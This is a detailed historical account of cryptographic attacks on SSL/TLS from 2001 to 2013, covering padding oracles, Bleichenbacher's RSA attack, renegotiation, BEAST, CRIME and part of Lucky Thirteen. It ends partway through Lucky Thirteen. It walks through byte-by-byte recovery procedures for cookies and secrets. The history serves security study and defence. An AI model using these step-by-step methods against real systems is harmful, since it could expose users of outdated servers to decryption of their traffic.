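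Each test checks a guess at a whole block. An attacker who knows everything in the block except a four-digit PIN needs at most 10,000 tests, but a random 16-byte cookie that fills a block has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try. The attacker must also be able to place chosen text at the beginning of a record after seeing the end of the previous one. Moeller thought this infeasible for most applications. In papers of 2004 and 2006, Gregory Bard argued that malicious code running in the victim's browser could supply the text, and the BEAST attack of 2011 did this in practice.

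Moeller also noted that the attack would fail if the MAC came at the start of each record instead of after the data, because the attacker could not predict the MAC and so could not control the first block.

He proposed a repair that worked within the existing protocol. Before each record of real data, the sender transmits an empty record, whose ciphertext contains only an encrypted MAC and padding. The last block of that ciphertext becomes the IV for the real data, and the attacker has to choose the text before seeing it. OpenSSL adopted this on 9 May 2002. Both specifications allow empty records, but some programs rejected them, most notably Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser. On 30 July OpenSSL therefore let programmers turn the protection off. SSL_OP_ALL, an option that enables workarounds for other vendors' bugs, also turned it off, so a programmer who only wanted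 a server to work with every browser could lose the protection without noticing.

### Padding oracles

At the CRYPTO conference in August 2001, Hugo Krawczyk presented a proof that MAC-then-encrypt is not secure in general but is secure with CBC. He concluded that SSL was safe as used in practice. The evening before, Serge Vaudenay had presented an attack on CBC padding that the proof did not take into account. Moeller pointed out that the proof assumes a random IV, which SSL and TLS did not use, and that its conclusion fails if an attacker can tell a padding error from a MAC error.

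A padding oracle is any receiver behaviour that reveals to an attacker whether decrypted padding was valid. SSL 3.0 uses the same error message for bad padding and bad MACs, while TLS 1.0 uses separate ones, decryption_failed and bad_record_mac. The separate messages made padding oracle attacks easier, although they looked like an improvement in error reporting.

Here is the attack on a single byte, with bytes written in hexadecimal (00 to FF). The attacker has recorded two neighbouring ciphertext blocks, C1 and C2, and wants the last byte of the plaintext P2. That byte is 37, the code for the character "7". CBC decryption gives P2 = D(C2) ⊕ C1. The attacker can see that C1 ends in 5A but doesn't yet know that D(C2) ends in 37 ⊕ 5A = 6D.

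1. The attacker sends the server a false record that ends with a made-up block R followed by C2. Arbitrary blocks in front make the record long enough.
2. The server decrypts the final block as D(C2) ⊕ R and reads its last byte as the padding length.
3. If R ends in 00, that byte is 6D, or 109 in decimal. The server looks for 109 more bytes with the value 6D, does not find them and reports a padding error. The attacker tries R ending in 01, 02 and so on.
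4. When R ends in 6D, the last byte becomes 6D ⊕ 6D = 00. This is valid padding: a single byte, stating that no more follow. The server goes on to check the MAC, finds it wrong and reports a MAC error.
5. The different error tells the attacker that D(C2) ends in 6D. The secret byte is therefore 6D ⊕ 5A = 37, the character "7".

To find the block's second-to-last byte, the attacker makes R end in 6C, so that the last byte decrypts to 01, and varies the second-to-last byte of R until the server accepts the padding 01 01. The attacker finds the rest of the block in the same way. Occasionally the server accepts longer padding by chance, but the attacker can detect this by changing another byte of R and trying again. Each byte takes about 128 attempts on average. Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), calculates 1,024 attempts for an 8-byte block, so a 16-byte AES block would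 take about 2,048.

Vaudenay did not consider the attack very practical against TLS. A padding error is fatal in TLS, so the server ends the connection and both sides discard the keys. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle", because it explodes at the first wrong guess. An attacker with one try has a 1 in 256 chance of finding the last byte of a block and a 1 in 65,536 chance of finding the last two. TLS also encrypts its error messages, but Moeller replied that servers may write errors to a log, and that the growth of the log file could reveal which error occurred even to someone who was not allowed to open it.

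Small design choices determined how vulnerable other protocols with the same kind of padding were. WTLS, a version of TLS for mobile phones, sent padding errors unencrypted and usually kept the connection open, because phones of the time were too slow to set up new connections often. These two choices made the full attack possible. In SSH2, the MAC covers the padding and the receiver checks the MAC first, which prevents the attack whenever the optional MAC is in use.

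#### Canvel's timing attack

In February 2003 Brice Canvel, Vaudenay and two colleagues overcame both obstacles in TLS. They measured how quickly the server answered, so an attacker no longer needed to read the error message. A server that found bad padding skipped the MAC and sent its error at once, whereas a server that found good padding computed the MAC first and answered slightly later.

They also spread the attack over many connections. Each new connection has new keys, so C1 and C2 change, but a program may send the same secret every time. To test whether the secret byte is g, the attacker XORs g with the last byte of the new C1 and uses the result as the last byte of R. The padding is valid if g is right. Canvel and colleagues used this to recover the password that an email program sent each time it logged in to check for messages.

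Mozilla, which continued Netscape's browser, told its users what the attack required. The client had to keep reconnecting and resending the same data, the attacker had to be able to alter traffic, and the connection had to use a CBC cipher. Mozilla added that a large proportion of connections used the stream cipher RC4, which has no padding. This was true and reassuring in 2003, but it encouraged reliance on RC4, which researchers broke ten years later.

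OpenSSL had merged the two error messages in December 2001. On 19 February 2003, a day before the date on Canvel's memo, it released versions that compute a MAC even when the padding is wrong, so both cases take nearly the same time.

#### The order of operations

Neither repair changed the MAC-then-encrypt design that made them necessary. Vaudenay at first thought authentication was an excessive way to stop the attack. He considered appending an ordinary hash to the padded message instead, but David Wagner found an attack on that too. Vaudenay then recommended padding the message before encrypting and authenticating it, so that the receiver could reject a forged record before checking the padding.

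Programmers debated the same point after Canvel's attack. Anton Stiglic argued that if SSL had required encrypt-then-MAC, programmers would naturally have checked the MAC first and avoided the leak without knowing about it. Moeller (2003), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, distinguished three orders: pad-encrypt-MAC, pad-MAC-encrypt, and MAC-pad-encrypt (the order in SSL and TLS). He agreed that the first appeared safest.

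In November 2003 Wagner asked on the IETF's TLS mailing list whether a receiver could safely skip the padding check. Moeller said no and described how an attacker could replace a full block of padding with an earlier ciphertext block and learn one byte of that block's plaintext from whether the receiver accepted the record. In OpenSSL's summary, he called the weakness "intrinsic to the protocol" in SSL 3.0, whose receivers cannot check the padding. He thought the danger was limited because two programs that both supported TLS 1.0 would not easily end up using SSL 3.0. The POODLE attack used this weakness in 2014, relying on browsers that fell back to SSL 3.0 when a connection failed.

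### TLS 1.1: the response of 2006

The IETF took four years to publish a new version with these repairs. The change log in a draft by Dierks and Rescorla (2005) has an entry for 14 February 2002, six days after Moeller's message about chained IVs. TLS 1.1 was published in April 2006. In it, Dierks and Rescorla describe the revision as "some small security improvements, clarifications, and editorial improvements".

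The most important improvement was the explicit IV, a fresh block sent with every record. An attacker who does not know the IV in advance cannot prepare a block that cancels it. Dierks and Rescorla offered two equally strong ways to produce it. The sender can generate a random IV and use it directly, or put a random block in front of the plaintext and encrypt everything with the old chaining method. In either case, the receiver decrypts the record and discards the first block. They included the second method because it needed fewer changes to existing code and because some systems could not reset the IV quickly.

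TLS 1.1 requires receivers to report bad padding with bad_record_mac, the same alert they send for a wrong MAC. However, its definition of decryption_failed still allows receivers to send that alert instead, with a warning that the difference may help attackers. TLS 1.1 also requires receivers to check the padding bytes, which the TLS 1.0 text had not made explicit.

To stop Canvel's timing attack, programs must take essentially the same time to process a record whether or not its padding is correct. Dierks and Rescorla suggested that a receiver that finds bad padding should treat the record as having no padding and compute the MAC anyway. *Attack of the week* (2013), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains why this still leaves a timing difference. The receiver removes valid padding before computing the MAC but removes nothing if the padding is invalid, so the MAC then covers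 a slightly longer message and may take slightly longer to compute.

Dierks and Rescorla knew that this left "a small timing channel", but wrote that it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable", because the timing signal is small and MACs process data in large blocks, so a few extra bytes often take no extra time. They cited no measurements. Elsewhere in the document, they warned that attackers can use timing to attack a server's RSA operations over a network, at least from the same local network, so they could have been more cautious about the MAC. In 2013 the Lucky Thirteen attack exploited the channel. The manual of rustls, a newer TLS library that leaves out these cipher suites, calls the advice incorrect.

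TLS 1.1 also prohibited export-grade suites, but only in connections that used TLS 1.1, and a client could still offer them for use with older servers. The suite that every program had to support now used RSA key exchange instead of Diffie-Hellman, so it lacked forward secrecy. This change probably brought the standard into line with existing practice, since most websites had RSA certificates and the patent on RSA had expired in 2000.

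### What TLS 1.2 added and kept

TLS 1.0 and 1.1 built MD5 and SHA-1 into the handshake, so nobody could replace them without a new version of the protocol. This became a concern in 2004 and 2005, when Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a fast way to produce collisions (two inputs with the same hash) in MD5 and a theoretical attack on SHA-1. In the TLS 1.2 document of August 2008, Dierks and Rescorla let each cipher suite specify its own pseudorandom function (PRF), and they based the PRF on SHA-256 for all the suites they defined. A later suite can therefore use another hash function without a change to the protocol.

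TLS 1.2 also made signatures flexible. In earlier versions, an RSA signature covered both an MD5 hash and a SHA-1 hash, so a forger would have had to defeat both. In TLS 1.2 it covers a single hash, and a new field identifies the hash function. Clients can announce which hash and signature algorithms they accept. But TLS 1.2 permitted MD5 on its own, which is weaker than the old pair, and the SLOTH attack later exploited this.

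The other major addition was authenticated encryption (AEAD), which removes the problem of ordering padding, MAC and encryption. An AEAD cipher takes one key, the content, a number called a nonce that must not repeat under the same key, and some additional data that it authenticates but does not encrypt:

```
ciphertext      = AEAD-Encrypt(key, nonce, content, additional data)
additional data = sequence number + type + version + length
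```

The receiver's decryption function returns either the whole plaintext or a single error. TLS adds no padding of its own and has no separate MAC to check, so the receiver has no intermediate result to leak. This achieves what Vaudenay had recommended in 2002.

However, AEAD was optional. None of the 37 suites in the TLS 1.2 document uses it, and companion documents defined the suites that do, such as those based on AES-GCM. The suite that programs must support still uses MAC-then-encrypt. TLS 1.2 banned the decryption_failed alert, but its document repeated the note about the small timing channel word for word. It also kept optional compression and renegotiation, both of which attackers would soon use.

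### Bleichenbacher's attack and the old RSA padding

RSA key exchange had a padding oracle of its own, and its history is even longer. Before a client encrypts the premaster secret with the server's public key, it fills up the block in a format called PKCS#1 version 1.5:

```
00 02 | random bytes, none of them 00 | 00 | 48-byte premaster secret
```

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack on servers that reveal whether a decrypted block has this format. The client sends c = m^e mod n, where m is the padded block, e is the public exponent and n is the modulus. The attacker records c, picks a number s and sends the server c × s^e mod n. The server decrypts this to m × s mod n, because RSA preserves multiplication. The result is usually nonsense, and the server reports an error. Occasionally it begins with 00 02, and the server behaves differently.

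The attacker then knows that m × s mod n lies in a narrow range, which rules out most values of m. Further choices of s rule out more values until only one remains. This takes roughly a million attempts. The attacker learns the premaster secret of the recorded connection and can decrypt everything in it, but does not learn the server's private key.

Dierks and Allen included a countermeasure in TLS 1.0. A server that finds a badly formatted block should generate 48 random bytes, use them as the premaster secret and continue the handshake without reporting an error. The handshake then fails at the Finished messages, as it would if the block had the right format but the wrong content.

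By the time of TLS 1.1, PKCS#1 had a newer version with a more resistant format. Dierks and Rescorla acknowledged this but kept the old format "for maximal compatibility with TLS 1.0". They wrote that no variant of the attack was known to work against servers that followed their advice. TLS 1.2 kept the old format too. The newer format would still have required care, since Vaudenay mentions a similar attack on it by James Manger. But keeping the old one meant that every server's security depended on hiding the result of a check, as with CBC padding.

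In 2003 Vlastimil Klíma, Ondrej Pokorný and Tomáš Rosa found that servers could leak the same information when they checked the version number at the start of the premaster secret. TLS 1.1 told servers to substitute random bytes in that case as well. A correction submitted by Sebastian Schinzel, in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015), points to a timing leak in the TLS 1.0 countermeasure. The countermeasure hid the error message, but a server that follows it literally generates random bytes only when the format is wrong, which creates a difference in timing. TLS 1.2 addressed the timing leak ten years after Bleichenbacher's paper.

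### Slow adoption

A repair in a new version protects a connection only if both sides support that version. O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol*, from a handbook of the early 2000s, warned that TLS might take years to replace SSL. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 took longer to come into use than TLS 1.0 had. In 2010, Ivan Ristić surveyed about 600,000 web servers with valid certificates and found that fewer than a thousand supported TLS 1.1 and about a dozen supported TLS 1.2, while about half still accepted SSL 2.0.

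In September 2011 the Google engineer Adam Langley wrote on his blog, ImperialViolet, that common libraries still did not implement TLS 1.1, five years after its publication. He said there had been little urgency because people believed the CBC attacks were largely theoretical. A browser that supported TLS 1.1 also got no benefit from it until servers supported it too, and it risked failed connections to old servers that mishandled newer version numbers.

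OpenSSL, which many web servers relied on, added TLS 1.1 and 1.2 in March 2012. Internet Explorer had supported both on Windows 7 since 2009, but Microsoft left them off by default until 2013. Firefox turned them on in February 2014, almost eight years after TLS 1.1 was published and more than five years after TLS 1.2. By then both of the old CBC weaknesses had led to working attacks, BEAST and Lucky Thirteen.

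## 2009 to 2012: renegotiation, BEAST and CRIME

While few browsers or servers supported TLS 1.1 and 1.2, engineers and security consultants found three ways to attack the protocol as the web used it. The attacks exploited renegotiation in 2009, chained IVs in 2011 and compression in 2012. Upgrading to TLS 1.2 would have prevented only the 2011 attack, by removing the chained IVs.

### An attacker's request in a victim's session

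On 4 November 2009 Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa showed that an attacker on the network could insert text at the start of someone else's encrypted session. Their paper, *Renegotiating TLS* (Ray and Dispensa, 2009), describes a flaw in renegotiation, a second handshake inside an existing connection. Martin Rex of the software company SAP had also found the flaw, and the next day Florian Weimer argued on a security mailing list that Rex deserved the credit for making it public first.

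Websites used renegotiation mainly to ask for client certificates. A site might require a certificate for only one directory, but its server could not see which page the browser was requesting until the encrypted request arrived after the first handshake. The server then renegotiated to ask for the certificate. HTTP had no way to tell the browser to resend its request, so the server applied the newly proven identity to the request it already had. Nothing in the protocol linked the two handshakes, so the server could not check whether the same client had taken part in both.

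The attack works like this:

1. The victim's browser opens a connection and sends ClientHello. The attacker holds the message back.
2. The attacker completes a separate handshake with the server and sends part of a request over that connection.
3. The attacker now sends the victim's ClientHello through the encrypted connection. The server treats it as the start of a renegotiation.
4. The attacker relays the remaining handshake messages. The victim's browser receives the server's genuine certificate and sees an ordinary first handshake.
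5. The victim's browser sends its request under new keys that the attacker does not know. The server adds this request to the text it received in step 2.

Giesen, Kohlar and Stebila (2013), in *On the Security of TLS Renegotiation*, illustrate the result with a pizza order. In a similar example, the attacker sends the first line and the beginning of the second, up to the space after the colon. The rest comes from the victim:

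```
GET /order?pizza=large&to=12-Elm-Street HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore: GET /menu HTTP/1.1
Cookie: account=7Q4X
```

The server does not recognise the X-Ignore header, so it skips that line, including the victim's real request. It then reads the victim's cookie, charges the victim's account and sends the pizza to the attacker.

The attacker cannot read the victim's data or the server's reply. For this reason, and because large sites already required an unpredictable value in every form to stop forged requests, IBM's security group judged the danger minimal for most websites. On 10 November, however, a graduate student, Anil Kurmus, used the flaw to steal Twitter login details, as Wilson reports in *TLS Renegotiation Vulnerability*. Kurmus began a request to post a message from his own account and left the message text open. The victim's request, including the login details, became the text of the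 message, which he could read on Twitter. The unpredictable form values did not help, because Kurmus was not forging a request from the victim's account.

The flaw dated from SSL 3.0, which introduced renegotiation. In their slides, *History of the TLS Authentication Gap Bug*, Ray and Dispensa show a few lines of client code that check the server's certificate correctly. The same code was safe with SSL 2.0 but became vulnerable when a programmer linked it to a library for SSL 3.0 or later. They also found that the string "renego" appears only twice in the SSL 3.0 specification. Many programmers had probably never considered what renegotiation meant for their applications.

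### The renegotiation extension

The first patches disabled renegotiation. Ray and Dispensa estimated that this worked for at least 95% of sites, but it broke the anonymity network Tor, business services that relied on client certificates, and smart-card systems, some of which had millions of cards. They considered two other repairs that would have linked the new handshake to the previous one. The first was to mix the old keys into the new ones, but a standard interface to cryptographic hardware did not allow this. The second was to include the previous Finished message in the new handshake's hash. This was technically clean, but it changed the cryptographic calculations, so some sites would have needed years to deploy it.

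The IETF instead adopted an extension, an optional field in the hello messages. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* (Rescorla, Ray and colleagues, 2010) requires a client that renegotiates to include the 12-byte Finished value it sent in the previous handshake. The server replies with both sides' previous values. The field is empty in the first handshake on a connection.

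The attack then fails at step 3. The victim's browser is starting a new connection, so it leaves the field empty. The server expects the value from its handshake with the attacker, so it closes the connection. The attacker cannot fill in the missing value, because the new Finished messages cover the hellos and would reveal the change.

Some old servers broke off any handshake that contained an extension, although the TLS specification required them to ignore extensions they did not recognize. Rescorla and colleagues therefore also let clients signal support by listing a made-up cipher suite that no server can select. This worked because even faulty servers reliably skipped suites they did not know.

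A patched browser still could not protect its user when the server was unpatched. The attack looked like a normal first handshake to the browser, so the browser's only complete defence was to refuse every server that did not support the extension. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome at Google, doubted in January 2012 that any browser would be able to do this before 2020. In ImperialViolet's *BEAST followup* (2012), he wrote that the second site he tried, the bank Chase, still allowed insecure renegotiation. By July 2013, according to a survey that Giesen and colleagues cite, 82% of TLS websites supported the extension, 9% still renegotiated insecurely, and the rest did not renegotiate.

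### Triple Handshake

Giesen and colleagues proved in 2013 that the extension provides secure renegotiation, but their proof assumed that the attacker could not learn certain earlier secrets. If an attacker learned the keys of one phase of a connection, the client and server might not notice data the attacker had inserted in that phase. The researchers proposed adding a fingerprint of all the data exchanged before renegotiation.

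In 2014 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues published the Triple Handshake attack, in which the attacker does know those keys. The victim logs in to a malicious website, M, with a client certificate that another server, S, also accepts. M then impersonates the victim to S:

1. The victim connects to M using RSA key exchange. M decrypts the premaster secret, encrypts it again with S's public key and sends it to S. M also passes on the random values from both hello messages and makes both sides use the same cipher suite and session identifier. The two connections now have the same master secret, but their Finished values differ because M and S sent different certificates.
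2. The victim reconnects to M and resumes the session, and M does the same with S. Resumption skips the certificates, so M can forward every message unchanged. Both connections now have the same Finished values as well.
3. M sends S a request of its own. S then renegotiates and asks for a client certificate. M relays this handshake between S and the victim. The previous Finished values match, so the extension's check succeeds, and S treats M's request as the victim's.

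During the third handshake, the victim's browser sees the server's certificate change from M's to S's. Browsers accepted this change at the time, and their developers then made them refuse it. In 2015 the IETF published a more thorough fix, which calculates the master secret from a hash of the handshake messages, including the certificate, so connections with different certificates have different master secrets.

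The 2010 extension relied on the assumption that a Finished value identifies one handshake between two particular parties. That was reasonable for full handshakes but not for resumed ones. Sheffer, Holz and Saint-Andre (2015), in *Summarizing Known Attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram TLS (DTLS)*, note that the attack also defeats channel binding, which ties a login to one connection.

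### BEAST: one unknown byte at a time

In 2002 Bodo Moeller described a way to exploit chained IVs to test a guess at a whole block, which is useless against a long random cookie. Juliano Rizzo read Moeller's text in December 2010 and thought of a way to guess one byte at a time. His collaborator, Thai Duong, tested the idea and concluded that it could not work in browsers. In April 2011 Duong realised that the tests had been wrong, as he recalls in vnhacker's *BEAST* (2011).

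The attacker controls the address that the victim's browser requests, and the cookie comes later in the same request. Making the address longer or shorter therefore moves the cookie relative to the block boundaries. The attacker chooses a length that puts 15 known bytes and one unknown byte in the same block:

```
First choice of address:    ...|Cookie: sessid=?|...
Address one byte shorter:   ...|ookie: sessid=K?|...
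```

In the first line, only the byte marked with a question mark is unknown, so the attacker has at most 256 values to test. Suppose the byte is K. The attacker then makes the address one byte shorter, which moves the next unknown byte into the last position, and repeats the search. Duong and Rizzo (2011), in *Here Come The ⊕ Ninjas*, calculate an average of 128 guesses per byte. A 16-byte cookie therefore takes about 2,048 guesses on average and at most 4,096. If the cookie contains only hexadecimal digits, it takes at most 256.

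The attacker needs to be able to do three things:

- read the encrypted traffic;
- make the browser send requests with the victim's cookie to a chosen address;
- add chosen blocks to a request while the browser is still sending it, so that each guess can use the IV the attacker has just seen.

An ordinary image link was enough to trigger requests with the cookie, but adding blocks was much harder. Browsers tended to open a new connection for each request, and every request began with fixed text such as "GET /", so the attacker could not control the first block. Duong and Rizzo read browsers' source code but could not make the standard JavaScript request function send data in stages.

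They found a way with WebSockets, a new browser feature for two-way connections. Its early version put a zero byte before every message, so the attacker did not control the whole first block. Duong solved this by using two blocks. The attacker builds a table, which needs at most 256 entries, of cipher inputs whose encrypted outputs they already know. For the current IV, they choose an entry that makes the first plaintext byte zero, so they know the first block's ciphertext before the browser sends it. The browser XORs that ciphertext into the second block, which the attacker controls completely and uses for the guess.

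#### The demonstration and the Java flaw

Browser developers were already replacing the early version of WebSockets for unrelated reasons, and the new version blocked the attack. Duong and Rizzo switched to a Java applet, a small program that a web page could run through a browser plugin. Java could send a request piece by piece, but its same-origin policy was supposed to keep one site's applet from connecting to another site. Duong searched Java's source code and found a separate flaw that let the applet get around this policy.

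Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong demonstrated the BEAST attack at the ekoparty security conference on 23 September 2011. Rizzo had chosen the name before deciding what the letters would stand for. An early version was so slow that cookies expired before it could decrypt them, but the final version decrypted a long PayPal cookie in minutes.

Duong and CERT, an organisation that coordinates reports of security flaws, disagreed about how much the demonstration depended on the Java flaw. CERT said an effective attack appeared to need some way of sending specially crafted requests across sites. Duong objected that the Java flaw could not reveal existing cookies by itself, whereas BEAST could. Both points are right, because the weakness in TLS exposed the cookie but this exploit needed the Java flaw to use that weakness. Fixing only Java would have left the protocol open to attack through the next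 browser feature with similar abilities.

Langley pointed out in ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011) that an attacker who controlled the network usually had easier options than BEAST, such as keeping the victim on an unencrypted version of a site. PayPal was one of the few sites that told browsers always to use encryption, so it was a good target for showing what BEAST could do that easier attacks could not.

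### Splitting records and switching to RC4

Duong and Rizzo had sent their paper to Google, Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft, Opera and Oracle before its planned publication in July. Most of the technical debate took place in a Mozilla bug report, *Rizzo/Duong chosen plaintext attack (BEAST) on SSL/TLS 1.0*. One browser engineer wrote there that the attack was far "down my list of problems", since the new WebSockets would block it. Duong and Rizzo replied that later technologies could make the attack possible again, and that application designers expected TLS to protect their data whatever they built on top of it.

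The Register reported in *Hackers break SSL encryption used by millions of sites* (2011) that virtually all encrypted connections still relied on TLS 1.0. Langley explained that even wide support for TLS 1.1 would not have been enough, because browsers retried failed connections with SSL 3.0 to cope with faulty servers. An attacker could therefore cause a failure and bring back the chained IVs.

That left Moeller's repair from 2002, which sends an empty record before each record of data. Google's engineers tried it in Chrome again. Some Oracle servers closed the connection when they received an empty record, so Google withdrew the change. Duong recalls a period when no vendor seemed willing to patch.

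Xuelei Fan, who worked on Java security at Oracle, suggested a variation called 1/n−1 record splitting, in which the browser puts one byte of data in the first record and the rest in the next. With AES and a SHA-1 MAC, the first block of the first record contains that byte and 15 bytes of the MAC. The attacker cannot predict the MAC, so they cannot choose the block to test a guess. By the time the browser encrypts the rest of the data, the IV is unpredictable too. Because the first record isn't empty, the change also avoided failures on servers that mistook an empty record for the end of the data.

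But other programs assumed that a request would arrive in one piece. Google added record splitting to Chrome 15 and removed it a couple of days later, because users could not log in to several large sites. The sites made repairs, and Google kept the feature in Chrome 16. Langley and a colleague spent much of their time emailing and calling site owners. In January 2012 Microsoft turned on the same protection in Internet Explorer. The remaining faulty sites now failed there too, which took some pressure off Google. Firefox was due to follow within weeks.

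Some failures were hard to explain. In a Mozilla bug report, one tester found a server that rejected first records with 1, 8 or 15 bytes of data but accepted those with 16 or 32. Fedora, a version of Linux, temporarily dropped the protection because it broke a messaging program, as sparks complained in *Fedora still vulnerable to BEAST*. Apple did not enable the protection in its desktop operating system until October 2013, according to Ivan Ristic's blog.

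An easier option for server operators was to configure their servers to prefer RC4, which doesn't use CBC. Google's servers already preferred RC4, partly because of CBC's history, and the security companies Qualys and F5 recommended it. In 2013, Paterson's *TLS Security* cited a survey of 16 billion connections, about half of which used RC4.

This protected users whose browsers did not split records, but it moved much of the web to a cipher with weaknesses that cryptographers had known about since 2001. Qualys also ran a popular server test that lowered a site's rating if the server did nothing about BEAST, which gave operators another reason to choose RC4. In September 2013, six months after researchers published new attacks on RC4, Qualys' *Is BEAST Still a Threat?* (2013) announced that the test would no longer apply this penalty. A week later Ristić updated his deployment guide to advise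 against RC4.

### CRIME: measuring compressed cookies

Rizzo and Duong presented their next attack, CRIME, at ekoparty in September 2012. It worked against RC4 as well as AES, and against TLS 1.2 as well as TLS 1.0. CRIME exploits TLS compression, which shortens the data before encryption. An eavesdropper can still see the length of each encrypted record, and with compression that length depends on how much the data repeats itself.

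DEFLATE, the usual compression method, replaces a repeated string with an instruction to copy the earlier occurrence. Suppose the browser sends the line `Cookie: sessid=K7Q2`. The attacker knows everything except the last four characters and can make the browser request an address that contains `sessid=` followed by a guess. To keep the arithmetic simple, count three bytes for a copy instruction and one for every other character:

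```
Address contains   Cookie line after compression       Length
sessid=A           Cookie: [copy 7 characters]K7Q2     8 + 3 + 4 = 15
sessid=K           Cookie: [copy 8 characters]7Q2      8 + 3 + 3 = 14
```

The correct guess extends the repeated string by one character and makes the record one byte shorter. The attacker then tries `sessid=KA`, `sessid=KB` and so on until `sessid=K7` produces another short record. Finding each character takes at most as many tries as there are possible characters, as in BEAST.

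With RC4, the one-byte difference is visible. CBC padding hides most small differences, but the attacker can get around this by adding filler until the compressed request is just over a block boundary. With AES and a SHA-1 MAC, for example, 284 bytes of compressed data produce 320 bytes of ciphertext, while 283 bytes produce 304. DEFLATE also gives common characters shorter codes than rare ones, so a wrong guess can occasionally produce a short record. The attacker therefore has to rearrange the request and retest any guess that produces a short record.

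CRIME requires less of the browser than BEAST. The attacker only has to trigger complete requests and observe their lengths. Ordinary image links can trigger the requests, without a plugin or same-origin flaw. Duong and Rizzo had mentioned compression only in a footnote of their BEAST paper, where they wrote that it prevented BEAST from working directly and that few people used it.

The cryptographer John Kelsey had described the underlying problem ten years earlier in *Compression and Information Leakage of Plaintext* (2002). He showed that compressed length reveals information about encrypted data, and that an attacker who can add text to a secret before compression may be able to recover the secret. In 2004 the IETF defined DEFLATE compression for TLS, while warning in the same document that lengths could leak information. As with chained IVs, the warning had little effect until someone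 demonstrated an attack that stole a cookie.

The repair was much easier this time because compression was optional, so either side could disable it without breaking the connection. Google turned it off in Chrome, and Internet Explorer had never supported it. In 2015 the IETF advised disabling TLS compression, and TLS 1.3 removed it.

#### TIME and BREACH

Websites also compress their pages at the HTTP level, before the data reaches TLS. In March 2013 Tal Be'ery and Amichai Shulman presented TIME, which applies Kelsey's idea to these compressed replies. The attacker does not need to watch the network, because a script in the victim's browser measures how long a reply takes to arrive. The script first adjusts the reply's size so that one extra byte forces the server to wait for another round trip before finishing.

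That August, Angelo Prado, Neal Harris and Yoel Gluck presented BREACH, in which the attacker observes the length of the encrypted replies. The attack works on pages that repeat part of the request, such as a search term, and also contain a secret. The secret is typically the unpredictable value that protects a form against forged requests.

Sheffer and colleagues knew of no way to stop BREACH within TLS. They also write that disabling TLS compression stops TIME, which does not fit their description of TIME as an attack on HTTP compression. Turning off HTTP compression would stop BREACH but would make many pages much slower to load. Websites can instead disguise the secret differently in each reply, for instance by sending a fresh random string r together with r ⊕ secret. The browser or server can recover the secret from these two values, but the text the attacker has to guess changes with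 every reply.

### Why practitioners came first

The people behind these attacks mostly worked with deployed software. Dispensa and Ray's *History of the TLS Authentication Gap bug* (2010) describes Ray as a software engineer and Dispensa as the chief technology officer of PhoneFactor, which sold telephone-based login checks. Duong was working on a project at the security company Matasano when he realized from some SSL code what was wrong with his first tests of BEAST.

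Academics had studied TLS for years, but many were trying to prove it secure and had to simplify it first. Their proofs could be correct and still not cover attacks that used the missing features. Paterson, an academic cryptographer, listed padding, compression and the splitting of data into records among the details left out. The first full proof for an unmodified version of TLS appeared in 2012 and covered one cipher suite, without renegotiation. Giesen and colleagues found almost no earlier research on renegotiation in any protocol.

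Gregory Bard had published the main idea behind BEAST in papers of 2004 and 2006. Duong and Rizzo found these papers only after starting work, and thought people had ignored them because neither contained a practical exploit. Duong noticed how often Bard wrote "We believe" and banned the phrase from his and Rizzo's paper. Vendors still kept asking for a working program, which Duong and Rizzo did not have until shortly before the conference.

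Writing that program took weeks of work on browser plugins, Java and network timing. Cryptographers probably had little reason to do this work for a weakness they already considered proven, although several helped once the attack existed. Paterson reviewed the BEAST paper before publication, and in 2013 he and his colleagues studied the timing of real TLS libraries and the output of RC4.

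## 2013: Lucky Thirteen and the attacks on RC4

At the start of 2013, almost every encrypted web connection used either a block cipher in CBC mode or the stream cipher RC4, which many server operators had chosen to avoid BEAST. On 4 February, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, published an attack on CBC that worked even against programs that followed the TLS 1.2 specification exactly. On 12 March, they and three colleagues announced an attack on RC4. The only other choice, authenticated encryption, required TLS 1.2, which most major browsers did not yet support.

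### Counting compression steps

Under TLS 1.1, a receiver that found bad padding was supposed to compute the MAC anyway, as if the record had no padding. This left a small timing difference, and AlFardan and Paterson showed in *Lucky Thirteen* how to exploit it.

Before computing the MAC, TLS puts 13 bytes in front of the record's content: an 8-byte sequence number and a 5-byte header. The hash functions MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 process their input in 64-byte blocks, and run a routine called the compression function once for each block. (It is unrelated to the data compression behind CRIME.) They also add at least nine bytes of their own to the end of the message. A 55-byte message therefore fits into one block, while a 56-byte message needs two. HMAC also has to process the key twice and hash the first result again, which takes three more steps:

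```
Message length, including the 13 bytes     Compression steps
0 to 55                                    4
56 to 119                                  5
120 to 183                                 6
```

Each step takes roughly 500 to 1,000 processor cycles, less than a microsecond on the computers of the time.

Suppose the attacker wants to know P\*, the plaintext of a ciphertext block C\*, and that the block before it was C′. The attacker sends the server a false record with an IV and four more blocks. The last two are C′ ⊕ Δ and C\*, where Δ is a 16-byte mask of the attacker's choice. By the rules of CBC, the last block decrypts to P\* ⊕ Δ. With AES and a 20-byte SHA-1 MAC, the server has 64 bytes of plaintext, and three things can happen:

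| Last block ends in | Padding removed | Message covered by the MAC | Compression steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 byte | 13 + 64 − 1 − 20 = 56 bytes | 5 |
| 01 01, or longer valid padding | 2 bytes or more | at most 13 + 64 − 2 − 20 = 55 bytes | 4 |
| anything else | none | 13 + 64 − 20 = 57 bytes | 5 |

The MAC is wrong in all three cases, and the server always sends the same encrypted error message. But it sends the message slightly sooner when the block ends in 01 01.

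The attacker tries up to 65,536 values for the last two bytes of Δ until the error arrives early. If P\* ends in the characters "42" (34 32 in hexadecimal), this happens when the mask ends in 35 33. The attacker XORs those two bytes with 01 01 and gets 34 32. Longer padding can also produce an early error, but this is about 256 times less likely, and the attacker can rule it out by changing another byte of the mask. Once the attacker knows the last two bytes of P\*, the other 14 take at most 256 masks each, as in Vaudenay's padding oracle attack.

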